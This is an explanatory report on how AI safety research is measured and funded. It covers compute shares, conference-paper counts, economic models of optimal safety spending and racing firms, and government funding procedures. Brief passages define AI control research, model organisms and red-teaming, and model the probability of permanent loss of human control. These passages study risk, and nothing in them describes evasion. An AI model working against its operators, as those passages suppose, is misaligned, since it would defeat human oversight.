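Companies do most of their safety research in their own laboratories, so it never appears in lists of grants. Outsiders used to estimate the cost from staff numbers. One 2023 estimate multiplied the probable size of each safety team by the median salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The total for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was a rule of thumb taken from non-profit research groups, which probably use far less computing power than a large AI company.

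Anthropic has since published a direct measure. It estimated that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that companies report how they allocate computing power.

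The 6 percent covers one week and relies on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as safety. Its denominator leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of the whole company's computing is lower. It is also a poor guide to money or staff, because some theorists draw salaries but use hardly any processor time. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose computing power partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify.

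Two 20 percent figures from OpenAI are easy to confuse, and neither shows what the company spends on safety research. In 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI, a pledge cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring, an ongoing operation rather than research, adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). In a separate model, Gan assumes that 5 percent of a company's computing power goes to safety.

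### Counting papers

Researchers can compile a complete list of papers of a certain kind, which they can't do with grants, so they can calculate the share that concerns safety. In 2026 one group classified all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. They had a language model read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then placed each safety paper in one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

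| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The three conferences have had similar shares, so NeurIPS's absence probably has little effect on the percentage.

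Safety's share rose about 25-fold, but that multiple depends on a count of just nine safety papers in 2019. If the classifier missed another nine that year, the true increase was about half as large. The rise from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026 is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of papers.

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers across all years. The next largest are alignment training (457), which adjusts models to behave as people want; adversarial robustness (298), the subject of GARD; and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its faults. Some topics that get a lot of attention from safety organisations have very few papers. The classification includes nine on control, meaning methods to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its operators, and five on "model organisms", which are models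 deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it.

Those numbers are small partly because the count excludes preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The count measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, and it probably understates the output of specialist groups.

An abstract is also a limited basis for judging a paper. Authors can mention safety in the first sentence of a paper that mainly improves performance, or describe a useful safety method in purely technical language. As safety becomes more fashionable, authors may present the same kind of work as safety research, which would raise safety's measured share without any change in the research. The classifier's boundary between safety and reliability is fuzzy. The researchers published their rules and the model's reasoning for every paper,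 so readers can check a sample by hand.

### Who pays for safety papers

The same researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They could retrieve 954 of the 999 papers from 2026, and 150 of those, or 16 percent, were linked to a name on the list. In 2019, five out of nine papers had such a link.

The researchers estimate that the search missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to around 17 percent. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so work at those companies can't explain the missing links. Most of the other 800 or so papers probably came from university groups and companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and were funded from general research budgets.

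Adding up safety-labelled grants leaves out whoever paid for most of the conference papers. Among philanthropic funders, papers credited Open Philanthropy 120 times over the whole period and the next most frequent, the Long-Term Future Fund, only 10 times. Most of the recent conference papers have no visible link to Open Philanthropy, but grant data alone could give the impression that it pays for nearly all safety research.

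Searching the general grants of science agencies for safety projects is slow, but it would correct the grant total better than scaling it up. Dividing $566 million by 16 percent to get about $3.5 billion would be wrong because the $566 million also pays for courses, policy work and research that never reaches a conference. Papers also differ in cost, since one may need a graduate student and a few processors while another needs a large team. Until someone searches those grants, the philanthropic total is best described as what self-described safety funders give.

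### When safety work is also capability work

Both methods assume that the person counting can recognise safety research. The best-known challenge to that assumption came from Richard Ren and colleagues in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it.

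Many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, closely tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model, do no safety research, and still report progress on those tests, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Other benchmarks, such as those for social bias and for resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, had much weaker links with capability. Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can measurably separate from general capability.

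The study covered models that are now old, and the correlations may have changed. One could also reasonably object to using them to classify research. If more capable models really are more truthful, users benefit whatever the cause, and a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular project on truthfulness was useless. It does suggest that the improvement might have come without safety money, so the study is more useful to a funder choosing where to add money than to someone classifying past projects by their purpose.

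Later proposals have faced the same problem. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies log their computing work and publish how much goes to capabilities. They admit that the line between safety and capabilities work is hard to define, and they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, GARD would be capabilities research, because DARPA asked for fewer missed detections.

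Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it makes sense for them to risk counting some safety work as capability research so that companies can't hide capability research under a safety label. A funder using their rule would undercount safety because, as Gan also notes, legitimate safety research can advance capability. For a record of spending, it is better to tag such a project with both aims and publish the overlap than to force it into one category.

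### One set of papers, counted narrowly and broadly

The share of conference papers that counts as safety research depends a lot on which subfields are included. The narrowest count below includes only seven of the 17 subfields: scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check), dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, deception, the theory of AI agents, control and model organisms. The other rows add more subfields, and every share is out of the same 55,794 papers.

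| What counts as safety | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven subfields on overseeing or containing dangerous AI | 347 | 0.6% |
| Those seven and interpretability | 1,004 | 1.8% |
| All subfields except alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| All 17 subfields | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The share counted as safety changes almost sevenfold depending on which subfields are included. The largest changes come from subfields whose classification people reasonably disagree about. Alignment training makes models refuse some harmful requests, but it also makes them better at following instructions, which customers pay for. Interpretability research may reveal a model's hidden aims or help an engineer make the model faster.

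A wider definition would also include work on bias and other present-day harms. Researchers at Georgetown University used one for an earlier count, described in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). They put safety at 2 percent of AI research worldwide, 5 percent of papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, and 1 percent for China. In the conference data, safety made up only 0.6 percent of papers from 2019 to 2021. The definition explains only part of the difference, because the Georgetown count drew on a database of 260 million scholarly articles instead of three conferences.

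## Deciding how much safety should get

Safety research makes up less than a tenth of recent conference papers and of the research computing measured at Anthropic. Whether those shares are too small depends on what additional safety research would achieve and what people would give up for it. Nobody has measured either, so the existing answers come from a general principle and from economic models with assumed numbers.

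### Protective technology first

The principle is differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Gan traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it in a 2002 article on existential risks and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A funder can follow it without believing that anyone can stop a dangerous technology for good, because it also matters which technology arrives first. For example, if a new virus and its vaccine are both coming, it's better to have the vaccine first.

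Later work has made the idea more precise and questioned part of it. Gan calls his model, described below, a quantitative version of the idea because it moves computing power from one kind of research to another. He contrasts this with work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who study only the overall speed of technology. They show that faster development can lower total risk if standing still is also dangerous. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains that this is because faster progress can also bring safety sooner. A funder who slows everything down may therefore delay safety too.

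The main objection is that funders can't tell in advance which research is protective. Thomas Midgley's refrigerant, freon, looked like a useful product until it damaged the ozone layer. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, uses this case and a less familiar one from nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. The light-water design won because developers chose it for submarines, and by the time its safety became a public worry the alternatives were far behind. (Joshua Gans and Li Gan are different economists.)

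In Gans's model, a fixed number of scientists divide their effort between two technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. People find out only by using them. If a technology has been in use for a while and no harm has appeared, the chance that it is harmful falls to

*p*(1 − *u*) / [*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the original chance of harm and *u* is the share of the economy using the technology. With a 40 percent chance at the start and half the economy using it, the chance falls to 25 percent. For a technology that nobody uses, it stays at 40 percent. A supposedly safer alternative that never leaves the laboratory remains as doubtful as it was at the start.

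Gans assumes that the harm from a technology outweighs its benefit after one step of progress, but not after two. Dividing scientists between technologies provides an alternative if harm appears. Putting more of them on the leading technology, which Gans calls doubling down, can still be the better choice, because it may get that technology to the second step, where it is worth using despite the harm. He also finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than banning a line of research, because developers then take possible harm into account before anyone knows whether it is real.

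Both results hold only if society survives the harm and someone can pay for it. If AI caused human extinction, no second step would make up for it and nobody would be left to sue. The assumption about learning is also too strict for AI, since red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities find some faults before release. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, and finds that a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee.

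The objection is therefore strong against a funder who wants to pick the safer of two whole approaches to AI decades in advance, but weaker against paying for a particular defence that someone can test now. Even where the objection fails, a funder can use differential technology development only to decide which technologies to favour, not how much to spend on them.

### How much to spend in total

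*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives an amount. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

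In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until another dollar does as much good in reducing the risk as in consumption. That gives

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

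Jones also solves a fuller version that accounts for how effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and about ten years away, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The other rows each change one assumption.

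| Assumption | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5 |

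Halving the value of life nearly halves the ideal budget, but the remaining 8.3 percent is still very large. Jones gets large numbers even without counting future generations, so people who reject longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) can't dismiss his result on that ground. More effective spending can also lower the ideal budget, as the 80 percent row shows, because less money is then needed.

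The best amount to spend on safety can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, this is the case when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and what people would pay to avoid the removable risk (in years of GDP). In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The best amount would fall to zero if a life were worth less than about $3.3 million, if spending were five times less effective, or if the risk were 0.1 percent. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

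Jones takes the value of life from long practice in regulation, but his estimate of how effective spending would be is a guess. His equation treats the first dollars as the most productive. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion, some 500 times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. If there are too few trained researchers or good projects to absorb a sudden increase, the first dollars would achieve much less than the equation implies. Jones's model is good evidence that the stakes could justify far more spending, but not that spending 8 or 16 percent of GDP would achieve the safety he assumes.

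Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid doom, even if its probability were around 1 percent, the low end of AI experts' estimates. That figure is for removing the risk completely, which no funder can do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* criticizes Jones's work on more basic grounds, for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and not examining what it would gain by doing so.

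Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a related charge. A broker would help AI companies share computing power and data, and collect a fee large enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from their faster progress. In the model, companies accept this arrangement because dealing directly with each other is assumed to be expensive.

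### Dividing one company's computing power

Gan models how a company chooses what to run on its chips. A share of GDP is little help to a company making that choice, or to a regulator supervising one. The company in the model is in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

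The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The 75 percent probability of this at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main results at 25 percent. His figures show what follows from such judgments and aren't independent estimates of the danger.

Three relationships do most of the work:

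- **Capability** advances with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Better AI also speeds up the research, making it ten times as fast by the end for the same computing power.
- **Safety knowledge** builds up over time. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up learning by only 37 percent.
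- **Danger** at any moment is (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*). Here *h* is the danger of having a system that capable, *k* is the danger of making it more capable, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that comes later.

If the company cuts capability research from 50 to 40 percent of its computing power, the research has 0.8 of its former share and proceeds at √0.8, or 0.894, of its former pace at any given date and level of capability. The work that took 18 months would then take less than 18 ÷ 0.894, or about 20.1 months, because the company's total computing power doubles every six months and delayed research is done when the company has more of it.

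Counting the research done allows for this. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every 12 months instead of every six. At full speed, the company accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83, units of research in 18 months. The slower company works at 0.894 of that pace, so it reaches the same total when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 = 1.83 ÷ 0.894 = 2.04, which gives *t* = 19.3 months. Giving up a fifth of the computing power used for capability research therefore delays the company by about five and a half weeks.

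In Gan's model, slowing down does little to prevent catastrophe unless the company also does more safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 percent to about 72 percent if the company gives the freed 10 points to customers, but to about 53 percent if it gives them to safety.

Extra computing for safety can instead come from capacity that would have served customers, which keeps capability on schedule but gives customers less service during the period. To compare the two sources, Gan measures both in terms of lost customer service, and caps that loss at 11.5 percent of what customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. All the policies below the first row reach that cap.

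| Policy | Capability | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% | None |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Capability pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Customers pay, more safety early | 50% | Varies | Varies | 51.0% | None |
| Both pay, more safety early | Varies | Varies | Varies | 50.1% | 0.5 months |

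Policies that take safety's computing power from capability research meet the budget only if customers could not use the freed chips after the takeoff period. Gan's main result, the fall from 75 to 51 percent, comes from using more than a third of all computing power for safety at the start and returning to 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. The same policy lowers a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Early safety work is cheap because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer customers at that stage. It is also more useful because nearly all the danger is still ahead.

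Whether chips for safety should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens when the takeoff period ends and the company no longer needs its capability research. Taking chips from that research prolongs the period. If customers can use the freed chips as soon as it ends, their share jumps to 95 percent. Each month of delay then keeps them waiting for much better service, so the safety chips should come from customers during the period. If customers can't use the freed chips, their share stays at 45 percent and delay does them little harm, so capability research should give up chips too. Gan puts the break-even point at a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends.

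That threshold depends heavily on some of the assumptions. If the value customers get from extra computing power diminishes quickly, they lose less at first when some is taken away during the takeoff period, but more and more as they run short. Gan finds that this favours taking computing power from capability research instead. With one plausible curve for these diminishing returns, the threshold rises to 240 percent, which means the computing power should come from capability research whatever happens afterwards. Tripling the service budget also raises the threshold above 100 percent. The length of the takeoff period and the initial risk barely affect it.

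Extra computing power for safety should also come from capability research if that research already takes more than 64 percent of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability work to free up computing for safety. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

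The most fragile assumption is how much safety research achieves. Gan chooses a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, again following the AI Futures Project. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, full speed leads to catastrophe 98 percent of the time, and a safety share of 14.5 percent lowers that only to 97 percent. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues at full strength, the same safety share leaves the risk above 99 percent.

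### When rivals are racing

That model includes rivals only as a deadline, with no milestone allowed to slip by more than 12 months. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the competition itself. In its model, several firms want to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

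Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm gains 50 from winning if all goes well, every firm loses 100 if doom occurs, and the winner's AI causes doom 40 percent of the time. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10. But if a rival is certain to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −40, because a disaster caused by the rival hurts every firm. Racing with an even chance of winning is worth −25, the average of −10 and −40, which is better than staying out.

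Giving each firm more money or computing time always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more, so a subsidy meant for safety could increase the danger in a crowded race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The researchers also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, which would encourage private firms to be more careful.

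Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds rivals to his model. Three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, it would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent instead of 75 percent. That rule is far more drastic than anything in the previous table. By the formula used for the 19.3-month case, a 69-month period requires cutting capability research to less than a tenth of 1 percent of computing power. This is close to a pause, although the companies would have almost 3,000 times as much computing power at the end of the period as at the start.

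Requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety achieves much less, leaving the risk at 53.6 percent. In the single-company model, the same safety share gives a risk of about 46 percent if capability research stays at half. The difference is probably because racing companies respond to the requirement by speeding up, since greater safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous.

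The models differ on how much one company's restraint would slow its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a credible promise to go slowly should make competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and he warns that with other kinds of prize they might not slow down at all. Gan also fitted the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. His results show how strong competition would have to be to explain that choice, but they don't show that it is that strong.

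More money for safety may not end a race either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that face a risk of disaster whenever AI capability gets ahead of a slowly rising level of safety. When the firms are level with each other, they pause if capability is only slightly ahead of safety and race if it is far ahead. Racing remains a possible outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decisions, but the result suggests that the company in second place may be the hardest to persuade to develop AI safely.

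### When safety research speeds up capability

Gan tests whether safety research that also advances capability cancels out its own benefit, and finds that this spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly. In the test, each unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.5 percent then speeds up capability research by about 2 percent. At the higher share, the probability of catastrophe is 58.7 percent with the spillover and 58.0 percent without it.

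Not knowing about the spillover does more harm than its direct damage, which is small. Because safety work now brings the end of the period forward, customers lose less. A regulator who knew this could fit more safety research within the same budget, which would reduce the risk by another 5.4 percentage points. By contrast, learning whether safety research is more or less productive than expected hardly changes the best policy. On this model, a funder should first find out which safety projects also advance capability.

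The spillover of one-fifth is an assumption, and some kinds of safety work, such as alignment training, probably have larger spillovers. The test also involves only one company. In a race, published safety work that improves capability would help every competitor, and Gan's small estimate of the damage doesn't include that effect.

### Fixed shares

Many proposals set a share for safety without modelling what it should be. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023 also set a fixed share. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers, along with a monthly ceiling on risk.

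Applying the one-third rule to Gan's company shows what it leaves open. At full speed, safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9 percent. The company could reach a third in two ways:

- It could move 13.3 points from capability to safety. The takeoff period would then last 19.8 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 47 percent.
- It could keep capability research at 50 percent and take 20 points from customers. There would be no delay, and the probability would be about 46 percent, but customers would lose about a quarter of their service during the period.

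Both versions cost customers more than Gan's budget allows, so these figures don't show that a constant third is better than his 51 percent policy. They do suggest that a third is a reasonable share for a company that accepts his assumptions about risk. The rule doesn't cover who should pay, and it sets the same share every month, although early safety work is worth more in the model.

One argument for fixed shares is that a regulator can choose them before knowing how well safety research works. Gan found that, without spillovers, the best constant shares chosen this way came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant shares for a regulator who did know. Uncertainty about the science is therefore a weak reason not to set a share.

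A bigger problem is that safety research is so loosely defined that a company could meet much of a one-third target by relabeling work it already does. An auditor can see how much computing power a company uses, and a cloud provider can tell training from serving customers, but neither can easily check whether a project counts as safety research. Any fixed share therefore needs a published definition of safety research.

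The amount of money a share provides also depends on the budget it applies to. A third of US agencies' estimated spending on core AI research in fiscal 2025 is about $790 million. Jones's 1 percent of GDP is more than 350 times as much, so a government that accepted his argument could not reach that amount by reallocating its existing AI research budget.

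## How governments choose between civilian, commercial and military programmes

A government rarely chooses between civilian and military AI in one decision. The head of government's office publishes a strategy, the legislature gives money to agencies, and an agency spends part of that money on a programme with its own call for proposals. By the time reviewers compare projects, other people have usually decided what the money is for.

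In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of about 90 recommended actions. One was for DARPA to start a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge, an American university programme on the same subjects, involves all three bodies.

The documented recommendation matches AI Forge so closely that it is fairly safe to infer that one led to the other. Explanations of why a government funded something often mix documented facts with inferences like this, so it helps to ask whether the people who decided gave the reason themselves or an outsider inferred it from the timing or the budget.

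### Who picks the projects

| Procedure | Who decides | Main criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review at NSF | Outside scientists advise and NSF staff recommend; since August 2025 political appointees also review awards | Intellectual merit and broader impacts |
| Programme managers at DARPA | A manager proposes a programme, DARPA's leaders approve it, and government reviewers then judge the bids | The agency's standard questions, then technical merit, relevance to its mission and cost |
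| The Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute | Institute staff, with outside experts | Progress on problems in a published research agenda |
| The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | A programme director, with the agency's approval | Large possible benefits, even with a high risk of failure |

NSF doesn't list safety in either of its criteria for judging proposals. A proposal to make a model easier to inspect competes with proposals to make models faster. The applicant can present reduced harm as a broader impact, but reviewers don't have to reward that. NSF therefore gives weight to safety mainly when it issues a solicitation for safety research, as it did for the $20 million programme of 2023 and 2024. When such a programme ends, safety projects again compete with all other proposals.

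In an executive order of August 2025, President Trump told agencies to have senior appointees check grants against the president's priorities and to treat peer review as advice. Agencies can therefore reject a project that a review panel ranked first.

At DARPA the important choice comes before anyone submits a bid. Programme managers, who usually stay for only a few years, have to answer a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. In paraphrase, they are:

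- What are you trying to do, in plain words?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- What will it cost, and how long will it take?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, would show success?

The question about risks usually refers to the risk that the project will fail, and none of the questions covers who might be harmed if it succeeds. Safety can still be the problem a programme is meant to solve, as it was in GARD. But a researcher who wanted to study a harm with no military customer, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers, would have difficulty answering "Who cares?" at a defence agency.

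The British programmes avoid this difficulty by making safety their purpose. Applicants to the Alignment Project have to explain how their work would help with alignment, but not why alignment matters. However, ministers can redefine the mission. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept alignment research but stopped prioritising research on those subjects, without any reviewer having rejected it.

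ARIA's choices depend more on individuals. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do, grew out of the ideas of its first programme director, David Dalrymple. A director with other interests could have spent the same money on something else. Parliament also exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, so outsiders are less likely to find out which ideas it turned down and why.

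### Rivalry and growth as reasons

In the Action Plan, the White House describes AI as a race for global dominance that will bring the winner economic and military benefits. In keeping with this, its stated reason for funding interpretability is that developers can't fully explain what their models do, which makes the models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a narrow argument for safety research because it favours work on faults that hinder use.

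The plan also affects funding indirectly. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding discretionary money, and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risks. An agency that relied on the revised framework to define safety would have less reason to fund research on misinformation.

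The rhetoric of rivalry has had little visible effect on how federal research money is divided. Between the 2025 estimates and the 2026 request, funding for core AI research fell by about 23 percent both at the Defense Department and DARPA combined and at the civilian agencies. Excluding the Pentagon's one-off $100 million in 2025, the military fall was 11 percent, a modest advantage for defence. The effect of rivalry is much more visible in the Pentagon's requests for computing centres and drones.

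Outside the United States, governments also worry about depending on American or Chinese suppliers. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that this worry and high defence spending could help smaller countries build their own AI industries. Local companies would gain military customers, and some of what they learned would spread to civilian products, much as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley.

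Private investors are already responding. Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. But investment is weak evidence of spillovers, because it reflects what investors expect governments to buy. Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative and uses a very wide definition of dual-use AI, from ordinary cloud services to targeting software. The paper also leaves out ethics and battlefield usefulness, which a government would have to consider before using it to justify a programme.

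The case for a larger civilian share starts from the fact that funding is already a form of policy. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) pointed out that much US government money for AI came from defence and intelligence agencies, with substantial amounts from NSF and other civilian bodies. Much of it paid for general methods and training that any industry could use, but some went to capabilities officials wanted, such as surveillance and automated military decisions. If the funder's needs shape that targeted work, a larger civilian share should move some of it towards health, education or consumer protection.

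Brundage and Bryson credit a DARPA competition for driverless cars with helping to bring about the large corporate investment that followed, which suggests that military money can help start a civilian industry. It is not known how much a civilian funder would have achieved with the same money.

Advocates of civilian research often use the rivalry argument too, but it can win broad support without bringing in the money. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, recommended doubling non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed that target in 2024. Even under the wider definition of AI, the fiscal 2026 budget request contained about $2.1 billion for civilian agencies, less than 7 percent of the target.

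### The European Union's civilian-only rule

The European Union has had to argue in public about the civilian share because the law behind Horizon Europe, its research programme until 2027, requires an exclusive focus on civil applications. This rule applies to the purpose of the work, so researchers can develop a navigation system that an army might later adopt, as long as their project aims only at civil uses.

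The rule has little to do with safety. A civilian project can meet it even if it is pure capability research, and a project like GARD could fail it even though it makes AI more reliable.

In a white paper of January 2024, the European Commission set out three options:

1. Keep the rule, and make better use of the existing links between civilian and defence programmes.
2. Drop the rule in selected parts of the next research programme.
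3. Create a separate fund for research with both civilian and military potential.

The Commission at first seemed to favour a limited form of the second option, when it suggested exempting only the European Innovation Council (EIC), which gives grants to young technology companies and buys shares in them. It later went further than the second option. On 17 July 2025, research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva confirmed that dual-use projects would be eligible across the whole programme for 2028 to 2034, according to Science|Business, a research policy news service.

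Supporters gave their reasons at a Commission conference that September. Eszter Lakos, a member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party, said that whoever wins the technological race will also dominate militarily. Nikos Loutas, NATO's director of innovation, said that most innovation now comes from civilian companies and researchers, and that the war in Ukraine had shown how quickly and cheaply armies can adapt it.

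These are good reasons for armies to use civilian technology, but weaker reasons for the civilian research programme to pay for it, because the EU has other ways to do so. The Commission proposed €131 billion for defence, security and space in a new European Competitiveness Fund, along with a separate programme for defence research. A smaller scheme already exists. The Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026) announced the final adoption of AGILE, a €115 million programme for small defence companies, on 12 October. The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026) reported that AGILE can also pay for adapting civilian technology to defence. Supporters of the change can answer that designing for both uses from the start is cheaper than adapting a finished product.

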